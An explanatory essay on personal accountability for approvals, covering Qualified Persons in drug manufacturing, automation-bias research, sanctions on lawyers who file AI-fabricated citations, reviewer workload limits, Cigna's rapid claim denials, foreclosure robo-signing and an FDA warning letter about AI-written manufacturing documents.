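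According to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-112* (2026), dated 12 August, the firm's media fills failed on 21 June, 4 September and 4 November 2024, and others were inconclusive. The firm kept making and releasing sterile products. Its investigations were late and inadequate, and the root causes it gave were unsupported. On 18 February 2026, 20 months after the first of these failures and five days after an FDA inspection ended, it began recalling everything it had made between 27 March and 7 November 2024. It has since committed to suspending production of the products concerned.

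The FDA concluded from the firm's inspection history that its quality unit "is not able to fully exercise its authority and/or responsibilities". That history includes an August 2023 warning letter about similar violations and a January 2025 regulatory meeting, after which the firm did not complete what it had promised. The FDA told the firm to give the unit appropriate authority and sufficient resources.

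The FDA's "and/or" covers a quality unit that management overruled, one with too few people, and one that did its job badly, and the details fit all three. The FDA does not describe the unit trying to stop the batches and failing. The firm investigated complaints according to which client was involved rather than how severe the complaint was, which suggests that commercial priorities had influenced the unit's work. The missed stability tests look more like understaffing or disorganisation. The firm also promised better escalation procedures "to ensure proper awareness", so the people who could have halted production may not have known enough about the failures.

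The formal citation against the unit concerns inadequate written procedures and failure to follow them, and the FDA also told Yangzhou H&R to give its unit more authority and resources. The wording is therefore weak evidence that anyone overruled a refusal. The better evidence is that the releases continued despite three failed media fills in under five months. Either nobody in the unit tried to stop them, or somebody tried and failed. Either way, the unit's power to reject product under US regulations did not protect the people who used it.

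As part of its remedy, the firm will have an outside consultant oversee the quality unit for six months. This adds expertise and some independence, but the consultant can stop a batch only if the firm lets them. The FDA addressed its letter to the chief executive, named nobody in the quality unit and held executive management responsible for correcting the problems.

### What a bad approval can cost

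Certifying a batch exposes a QP to personal penalties. Under the EU directive, a QP can be suspended as soon as proceedings open. In the UK, a QP commits professional misconduct, intentionally or not, by certifying a batch without ensuring that the relevant tests and checks took place, or by certifying one that did not comply with GMP or its marketing authorisation. The professional body can strike the QP off its register, and the licensing authority can delete the QP's name from any manufacturer's authorisation. The code recommends indemnity insurance.

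Read literally, this covers an honest QP deceived by a forged record, because the batch still did not comply. A disciplinary panel would presumably take the deception into account, but the wording does not guarantee it.

Little is public about how often any of this happens, and there seems to be no published series of decisions against individual QPs comparable to the FDA's warning letters. Regulators may rarely find a QP at fault, or they may handle cases quietly by having the company replace the QP. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't judge how much personal risk a QP faces.

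In American criminal law, personal liability depends on a person's power within the company, not on whether they signed. The leading case, United States v. Park (1975), concerned food. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, when FDA inspectors found evidence of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. The agency wrote to Park, but a second inspection a few months later found that the problem remained. Acme pleaded guilty. Park argued that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but a jury convicted him and the court fined him $250.

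The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It was enough that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The government did not have to show that he meant harm or had personally done anything wrong. Park argued in effect that he had relied on other people, but his reliance was poorly founded because the FDA had already warned him about similar conditions at a warehouse in Philadelphia.

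The same rule applies to drug companies, since the offence comes from the same Act. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, but in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak.

The Court also allowed a defence for people who were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Presumably, a quality manager could use it if the chief executive ignored their rejections, but the chief executive could not. The UK code has no such exception, though a QP needs one less because they can always decline to sign.

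### Why a name might make people careful

The usual argument for naming an individual is that people take more care when they will have to answer for the result. It needs four premises:

1. The signer expects that someone will trace a bad approval to them and that it will cost them something.
2. This expectation makes them check more thoroughly.
3. More thorough checking finds faults that would otherwise get through.
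4. A signer who finds a fault can stop the item.

The last premise may have been false at K.C. Pharmaceuticals. Rereading the records more thoroughly would have achieved little at Jaloma, because a microbiologist had invented some of the entries. The lack of public cases makes it hard to tell whether QPs expect a penalty.

Frightened people may protect themselves by collecting more signatures from colleagues or refusing anything unusual, rather than by checking more. A QP who faces discipline for certifying a bad batch, but not for causing a shortage by rejecting a good one, has a reason to reject too much. That is probably the better mistake for most medicines, but shortages also harm patients.

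### Experiments on accountability and automation bias

Psychologists have tested how accountability affects checking mainly in people who work with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite having better information.

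In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how common these errors are when nobody has tried to prevent them. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid, which failed to report six of the events and gave wrong instructions six times. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

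| | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not mention | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it was really 94%. They followed the aid even when it was wrong, though a glance at the gauges would have corrected them. The aid still improved their performance overall, so removing it would have been the wrong response.

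Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested accountability in a similar simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds than students who did not. This is the best direct evidence for the second premise. But Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that the earlier experiments had a researcher in the room acting as an authority figure, which few signers have at work.

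A smaller experiment is consistent with this. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* had 52 students search for targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Only students who were not held accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid.

Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots with airline-type cockpit automation and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may add nothing. QPs are probably more like the pilots than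 the students. If so, another reminder of their legal duties is unlikely to change much.

Wilkins tested accountability without an authority figure. Forty people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Twenty expected an interview afterwards, and the other 20 believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, all related to sharing and scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so expecting an interview may not have made people feel more accountable.

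Telling people that they are responsible may not make them check more carefully. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports an experiment on AI-supported hiring in which participants told of their responsibility did not verify the system's output more, while those who learned about the system's errors did. A QP might likewise find a list of the laboratory's past errors more useful than a paragraph about professional duty.

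Recent evidence has not settled the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to fix its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan a more relevant study, which they registered in April before collecting data. They will measure separately how reliance is affected by who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI.

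In the experiments that found a benefit, the students typically faced a mild but near-certain consequence, such as having to explain themselves to a researcher within the hour, whereas a QP faces a severe consequence that is improbable and may be years away. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. On this evidence, having the QP explain a few randomly chosen recent certificates to a colleague each month would work better than reminding the QP of the risk of suspension.

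### Lawyers who sign filings with invented citations

Court filings offer a test outside the laboratory. A lawyer who signs a US filing is responsible for its contents, whichever tool produced them. Checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes, and a lawyer who can't find it can delete the citation. The third and fourth premises therefore hold about as well here as they will anywhere.

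Lawyers still file citations made up by AI systems. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British tracker has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

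Many of these people are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October. It found 885 by people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 so far in 2026. Of the 587, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Some of the better-known orders were:

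| Case | Year | What the court imposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mata v. Avianca | 2023 | $5,000 |
| People v. Crabill | 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer served 90 days |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | 2025–26 | $110,204, the largest sum in the database involving a US lawyer |
| Fletcher v. Experian | 2026 | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche | 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |

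Courts often punish lawyers more for concealing an error than for making it. Crabill found the problem before the hearing, did not alert the court and blamed an intern. In Fletcher, the judges wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser sanction. This seems a sensible use of personal liability, since it gives signers a reason to report the errors they discover.

The fines alone give lawyers little reason to check. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes an hour, which the lawyer values at $300, and that the fine for a fake is $3,000. On money alone, checking is worthwhile only if skipping it carries more than a one in ten chance of a fine. The real chance is surely much lower. Professional pride, clients and the risk of suspension must provide most of the motivation, and they are evidently not enough for some lawyers.

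An AI system may also make lawyers feel no need to check its output. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes puzzle experiments in which access to a chatbot made people more confident in their answers even when its advice was wrong. When the advice was wrong, only about 31% of answers were correct.

These numbers do not show that liability is useless, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, or how many more fakes there would be if nobody had to sign. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and he largely credits better AI tools. If he is right, better tools did more to reduce the count than two years of publicised sanctions did, though some lawyers may have learned from the sanctions too.

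The remaining errors may be harder to catch. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a filing that cited real cases but contained quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, the lawyer deleted the quotation marks but did not correct what the brief said about the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written AI rules and trained over 200 staff. The judge made him personally pay $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

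A Delaware case is closer to the position of a hurried QP. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The leniency is understandable, but he could have refused to put his name to a brief he had no time to check. A QP who certified our tablets on the same basis would risk a finding of misconduct.

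### When the named person absorbs the blame

A named person might escape the consequences of a bad approval, but they might also take too much of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

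In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture as well as the driver, but prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Ben Green takes the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm, and argued from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Such a policy then does harm by shifting responsibility onto the overseer and making a flawed system look safe enough to use. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* makes a similar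 point about people who remain formally responsible but rely too heavily on machine output.

A defender of batch release can reply that a QP is not in this position, because a QP can refuse to certify a batch they do not understand, and so it is fair to hold them to their signature. The powerlessness defence in Park rests on the same idea, that people should answer for what they could have stopped.

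But Vasquez could have stopped the car by braking. The power to refuse is of little use to someone who has only seconds to notice that they need it, after hours in which nothing went wrong. The QP is better off mainly because the tablets wait in quarantine, so doubt and delay both lead to the safe outcome. That advantage shrinks if the company treats a day's delay as a failure. The power to refuse also doesn't help a QP who is given a convincing forgery, because they have no reason to use it. Blaming that QP would be a fair example of what Elish describes.

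In practice, the drug regimes spread blame more widely than her argument might suggest. The FDA pursues the firm and its executives, and under EU law the QP's responsibility does not relieve the company of its own. A court comes closer to creating a crumple zone when it fines only the lawyer and spares a firm that has an AI policy, although that lawyer could have opened and read the cases.

The power to refuse is a weaker reply to Green, who objects partly that oversight reassures everyone else. If a QP cannot tell good files from bad ones, the power to refuse them makes the medicine no safer. Green wants organisations to show that people can perform the oversight before relying on them. Annex 16 requires qualifications, experience and knowledge of the product, but not quite this kind of evidence. A company must validate its autoclave, but it does not have to test how many faulty batch records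 its QP would catch if some were added to an ordinary week's work.

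## How many items one person can certify

A QP who catches most of the faulty batch records with five records to review may catch very few with fifty. Neither the European nor the American drug rules limit how many batches one person may certify. A company can meet the rules with one QP, or with a quality unit of one or two people.

### What counts as enough Qualified Persons

The UK guidance, the *QP Code of Practice*, is about as specific as the rules get. It requires enough QPs at each site to cover all the work, including any shifts. Both employed and contract QPs should spend enough time on site, and QPs who share a site should know what the others are doing. QPs who believe there are too few of them should tell senior management, which has a duty to provide the resources.

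All of this depends on someone's judgement of what is enough. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many batches QPs certify, so outsiders can't tell whether the typical number is two a day or forty. Similar vagueness occurs outside pharmaceuticals. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for AI language models and found that human oversight is often invoked without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

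There is a reasonable case for not setting a limit on how many batches one person can certify. A batch of paracetamol tablets with no deviations might need a short review, while a biological medicine made at three sites with a dozen deviations could take days. A single limit would be too strict for the tablets and too lax for the biological medicine.

A QP also has work that isn't tied to any particular batch. Suppose a QP works 2,400 minutes a week and spends half of them on audit reports, deviation trends and walking through production. That leaves 30 minutes each for 40 batches. If output doubles and the company hires nobody, the QP must either halve the time per batch or give up the general work. Without the general work, the QP would gradually lose good grounds for relying on other people, but this option is tempting because every file would still get its 30 minutes and look properly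 reviewed.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, expresses the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items in a period, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip some items or review all of them less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

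If the load keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. By Naito's formula, when load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Drug companies mostly avoid this problem because they decide how many batches to make, and each batch costs money. Naito's argument is about institutions that must accept whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

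### What a reviewer catches in a day

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when one person has more items to review than time allows. The items could be batch records, insurance claims or anything else that a person must approve.

A reviewer has 480 minutes a day and divides them equally between the items, 2% of which are defective. The chance of catching a defect in *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), so a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a defective item finds the defect about 63% of the time, and one who spends twenty minutes finds it about 86% of the time.

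| Items per day | Minutes on each | Defective items | Caught | Missed | Share of approved items that are defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.6% |
| 400 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 1.8% |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 80 | 0.95 | 79 | 2.0% |

Going from 400 items a day to 4,000 adds 72 defective items, but the reviewer catches only about 0.05 more of them on average. One item in 50 is defective, and in the first moments on a defective item the reviewer finds the defect at a rate of 10% a minute. However many items arrive, 480 minutes of review therefore yield an average of at most 480 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.96 defects.

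The last column is the one that matters to somebody relying on the signature. At 40 items a day, approval reduces the chance that an item is defective from 2% to 0.6%. At 4,000 items a day, the chance stays at almost exactly 2%, so the signature carries almost no information, even though the reviewer worked a full day and caught more defects than the reviewer with 40 items.

The formula overestimates what a hurried reviewer catches because it assumes that even the first few seconds on an item are useful. In practice, the reviewer has to open the file and see what it is about. If that takes the first minute on each item, the reviewer catches 0.53 defects at 40 items a day, 0.16 at 400 and none at 4,000. Beyond some point, then, adding more items reduces the number of defects the reviewer catches.

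It also leaves out the work of responding to a fault. Naito counts this as part of the load, since a reviewer who finds a fault has to write it up and see that somebody deals with it. A reviewer who is already behind therefore has a reason not to find any.

### Review by exception

A reviewer who knew which items were likely to be defective could spend the time on those. Suppose a computer flags 40 of the 400 items, and these include 90% of the defective ones, or 7.2 of the 8. The reviewer spends the whole day on the flagged items, at 12 minutes each, and catches 70% of the 7.2, or about 5.0, compared with 0.90 when reading all 400. The number of defective items that get through falls from 7.1 to about 3.0, without adding reviewers or hours.

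This is the argument for review by exception, in which people review only the entries that a validated system flags as abnormal. The batch record for our tablets might have 300 entries. An electronic system could check each one against the approved limits and show the reviewer only those that are missing, out of limits or altered after the event. The reviewer would then see only the entry for the dryer that ran ten minutes too long.

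A reviewer who reads only the exceptions relies on the system much as a QP relies on a laboratory. The US quality unit has to review the whole record, so a unit that works this way is treating the computer's comparison as its review of the rest. That is defensible only if the company knows how good the comparison is.

The result in the example depends on the flagged items containing 90% of the defects. If they contained only half, the reviewer would catch 2.8 defects a day. If they contained less than about 16%, the reviewer would catch more by ignoring the flags and skimming all 400 items. The company can test the system by giving it items with known defects. If it flags all of 29 such items, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of defects of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for sampling tablets. The company has to repeat the test when it changes the system,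 the limits or the product.

The words "of that kind" matter. A system that checks entries against limits will always flag an out-of-range drying time but will almost never flag an invented result, because people who invent results choose plausible ones. The results for samples that Jaloma's microbiologist never took would have passed. Shimoga's failing assay would also have passed, unless the system read the instrument's own list of injections instead of the figure in the batch record. Testing the system on 29 out-of-range entries would not have revealed either weakness.

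Nobody looks at the unflagged items, so nobody learns what the system missed. The remedy is to audit some of them at random. Suppose the reviewer spends 48 minutes a day reading four unflagged items thoroughly. This leaves a little less time for the flagged items and reduces the day's catch from 5.0 to about 4.8.

Those four items will hardly ever contain a defect while the system works, since an average of only 0.8 of the 360 unflagged items is defective. The audit would find one about every 160 working days. Suppose a software update breaks the system, so that it flags 40 items at random. The reviewer's catch among flagged items drops from 4.8 a day to about 0.5, which looks as if the factory had improved. The audit would reveal the fault, because it would now find a defect every 18 working days on average. Over 60 working days it would find three or four, whereas it would probably find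 none if the system were working.

Eighteen days is slow, and hundreds of bad items could get through in several weeks. A sensible company would therefore audit more if the number of exceptions that turn out to be real suddenly fell.

### Why people miss rare defects

Experiments on visual search suggest that reviewers miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, which the arithmetic so far doesn't account for. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, because they had learned that there was usually nothing to find.

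Professionals show an effect similar to the one seen in those laboratory volunteers. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Another study led by Evans found that readers of cervical smears also missed more abnormalities when few slides were abnormal.

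Reading a batch record differs from searching a picture, so the percentages may not carry over. The mechanism probably does, since a QP who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 files has good reason to read the next one faster. Naito argues that the same will happen with AI output, and that as models become more accurate, people will spend less time judging each item, largely by skipping checks. Naito based this prediction on earlier research and did not test it.

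Reducing defects is still worthwhile, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them when they are rare. If a factory reduced its defects from 2% of items to 0.2%, and its reviewers then missed 50% of defects instead of 30%, the defective items that got past review would still fall from 0.6% of all items to 0.1%. But a company that assumes its reviewers still catch 70% of defects will overestimate how much protection they add.

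The effect gives a second reason to use a screen. In the example, 18% of the 40 flagged items are defective, compared with 2% of the whole pile, so the reviewer finds a defect several times a day and has less reason to stop paying attention. The random audit makes inattention more likely, because only about one unflagged item in 450 is defective and an auditor who reads four a day will go months without finding a defect.

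One answer is to plant known defects among the real items, as the mammography researchers did. This keeps the reviewer alert and measures how many defects the reviewer catches. A drug company would need to do this carefully, because data integrity rules exist to prevent fake batch records. The company would have to keep the fakes out of the official records and make sure that nobody could ship anything based on one.

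### The limit on cervical smear slides

In the United States, the people who read cervical smears have both a legal limit on their workload and a compulsory audit. A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells that a trained reader, usually a cytotechnologist, searches under a microscope for signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, and an abnormal slide may contain only a few abnormal cells. Congress demanded a limit in 1988 after press reports of "Pap mills", laboratories where poorly paid staff rushed through huge numbers of slides and missed cancers.

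CMS, the agency that oversees US clinical laboratories, tells its inspectors that the federal rule allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, or an average of 4.8 minutes each. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may read at most 50. The limit covers a person's work at all laboratories, so someone who has examined 100 slides at one can't examine more at another that evening.

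The figure of 100 is a maximum, and the rule forbids laboratories from using it as a performance target. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must set a separate limit for every reader, based on that reader's performance, and reassess it at least every six months.

The rest of the scheme is close to review by exception, with a person as the screen:

- The supervisor confirms every cervical slide that the reader considers abnormal, or that shows reactive or reparative changes.
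- A second qualified person re-examines at least 10% of the cases that the reader considered negative, before the laboratory reports the results.
- The laboratory selects these cases at random and includes some from patients at higher risk. CMS wants the reader not to know which ones it will choose.
- When a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory looks again at all of that patient's negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them.

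The re-examined slides also count towards the second person's daily limit. Without that provision, a laboratory could comply with the audit by giving the slides to someone who had already reached the limit.

Re-examining 10% of the negative slides corrects few mistakes directly. If the second reader spots 80% of the abnormal slides that the first one missed, the audit catches 8% of the first reader's misses. The audit is more useful for measuring how often the first reader misses abnormal slides. Suppose a reader examines 12,500 slides in six months and 5% are abnormal. The audit should find about 10 mistakes if the reader misses 20% of the abnormal slides, and about 20 if the reader misses 40%. That difference is usually enough to tell a good reader from a poor one and to justify lowering the poor reader's limit.

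Automation has complicated the counting because some devices pick out the parts of a slide that most need a human look. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a slide counts as half if the reader looks only at those parts and sees nothing abnormal, and as one and a half if the reader then examines the whole slide. A reader who fully examines one slide in five could therefore do about 142 a day. This adjustment is sensible in principle because it ties the limit to the work rather than the number of slides.

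People in the field disagree about what the limit should be. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a federal advisory committee, cytology consultant Gill (2012) argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that changing numbers alone would not be enough. Roberson (2012) told the same committee that the rule predated automated screening and needed more flexibility. New York has long been stricter, normally allowing 80 cervical slides a day and up to 96 for readers with a good record. Proposed revisions in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would apparently raise the limit to 100.

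A daily limit suits slides better than batches because slides are fairly alike, but the rest of the scheme doesn't depend on that similarity. A drug company could set each QP's workload individually, have a colleague repeat a random tenth of the reviews that found no problems, and reduce a QP's workload if colleagues keep finding problems the QP missed. Neither Annex 16 nor the UK code requires this.

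### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In health insurance, review by exception has gone wrong at the human step. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the insurer Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. Its software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts as justifying the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for rejection.

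According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000, or roughly 3,000 per working day. At 1.2 seconds each, those would have taken about 40 hours over the two months. A former Cigna doctor said submitting a batch of 50 took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records.

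In a reply published that July, Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation of a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In Cigna's account, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and is used only after the patient has had them. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the rejections are less than 1% of the company's total claims. The billing doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also says that the matching involves no AI and that its medical directors do review the mismatches.

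According to Cigna's figures, only 6% of claims go to a person, which makes the system look like a selective screen. This is a good arrangement if the person spends 12 minutes on each claim, as in the earlier example. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the same formula gives a one in 500 chance of noticing a wrong rejection. The signature made what was in effect the software's decision look like a doctor's.

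Cigna can reasonably argue that comparing two codes needs no medical judgement, and that a doctor who spent ten minutes on it might add nothing. That is a reason to tell patients that their codes did not match. But when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, its letter said the test was not medically necessary, and one of its medical directors signed the letter. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, and van Terheyden got the money only after an independent reviewer overruled the company, seven months after the test.

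Appeals like this one are a poor substitute for a random audit. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx rejection, and those who appeal may differ from those who pay. The company gave its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases. A smear laboratory must count slides too, but it must also measure how many each reader gets wrong.

Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the process was lawful. In 2025 the judge let part of the case continue because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate whether care is needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He also accepted that three plaintiffs could not show that PxDx had rejected their claims, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim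 denial lawsuit* reports.

Two named plaintiffs remained by 24 August 2026, when the parties filed the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the existing schedule set the trial for the end of November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

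### Ten thousand foreclosure papers a month

In many American states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's house. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee of the company managing the loan confirms from personal knowledge how much the borrower owes. In 2010 it emerged that an employee of one such company, GMAC Mortgage, had testified to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. He had not checked the facts in them himself or signed them in front of the notary who certified his signature.

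Ten thousand affidavits a month is about one a minute for somebody who does nothing else. That is 50 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent per item, and it might be enough to check a name and a total against a screen. But the GMAC signer could rely less on other people than a QP can, because his affidavits claimed personal knowledge, which a QP's certificate does not. Any affidavit he signed without looking was therefore false, even if the borrower owed the full amount.

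The lenders' main defence was that most of the borrowers had stopped paying. That was probably true, but it did not make the affidavits valid. The situation resembles that of the tablets that pass every test after an unvalidated process. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders soon stopped foreclosures when similar practices came to light. In 2012 five of them, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

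Hiring more signers would have given each one more time per file, but the affidavits would still have been false unless the signers used that time to check the records. The settlement required signers to review the supporting evidence before signing, and it barred the companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

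## AI-written documents under drug-manufacturing rules

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, relied on documents that AI had written. Unlike GMAC's signer, who had about a minute for each affidavit, Purolea probably had enough time to read them, but nobody there seems to have known what they should contain.

### The Purolea letter

FDA investigators inspected the factory from 28 to 30 October 2025. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, the firm told them it used AI agents (systems that can carry out a task in several steps) to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the templates for individual batch records. The firm had not reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate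 and complied with CGMP.

The investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its process. When they pointed this out, the owner said the firm hadn't known that validation was required because the AI agent hadn't mentioned it.

The FDA cited the missing review as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires the quality unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule does not mention AI, and BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) points out that the agency did not need an AI-specific rule. The violation would have been the same if Purolea had copied its procedures from another company.

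Purolea had already stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA also advised the firm to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation, and asked how Purolea would verify the products still on sale.

This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*. Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted there, considers it the first to go into detail.

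It is hard to tell how much of the trouble AI caused. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in Purolea's factory. The firm released products without testing them for microorganisms, accepted suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and did not review batch records before release. Yangzhou H&R had several of the same failings, and the FDA reported no use of AI there. Purolea might well have skipped validation even without a chatbot. The letter is therefore weak evidence that AI makes factories worse, but better evidence of what happens when the person who should check an AI system's work relies on the same system to learn the rules.

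### Why the reviewer could not see what was missing

The FDA did not describe a backlog or an overworked quality unit at Purolea. Volume is also less of a problem for documents like these than for batch records, because a firm writes a master record once and uses it many times. If a master record is used for 200 batches, an eight-hour review of it works out to only 2.4 minutes per batch.

The same repetition makes a mistake in a master record more serious. Suppose an AI system drafts the master record for our paracetamol tablets and leaves out the hardness check. Operators follow the instructions, so every batch record is complete. A reviewer comparing one with the master finds no deviation, because the step is missing from both. The best chance to catch the mistake is when the quality unit approves the master record.

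Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. If a draft tells operators to dry the powder at 400°C, someone with a little experience may notice. A reviewer can notice a missing hardness check only by knowing, or looking up, that there should be one. Purolea's owner could have spent more time on every document, found every sentence sensible and still not have learned that the law requires process validation.

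A current AI model would very probably answer correctly if asked directly whether US rules require a drug maker to validate its process. But a person who has never heard of validation has no reason to ask. The FDA did not publish what Purolea asked its agent, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI gave a bad answer or a reasonable answer to a narrow question.

BioPharm International suggests a way to make omissions visible. Before asking an AI system for a draft, staff collect the approved sources that the document must agree with, such as the product specification and the validation report. A process expert then compares the draft with those sources and with what the site actually does. The quality unit approves the result, and the firm keeps evidence of the review.

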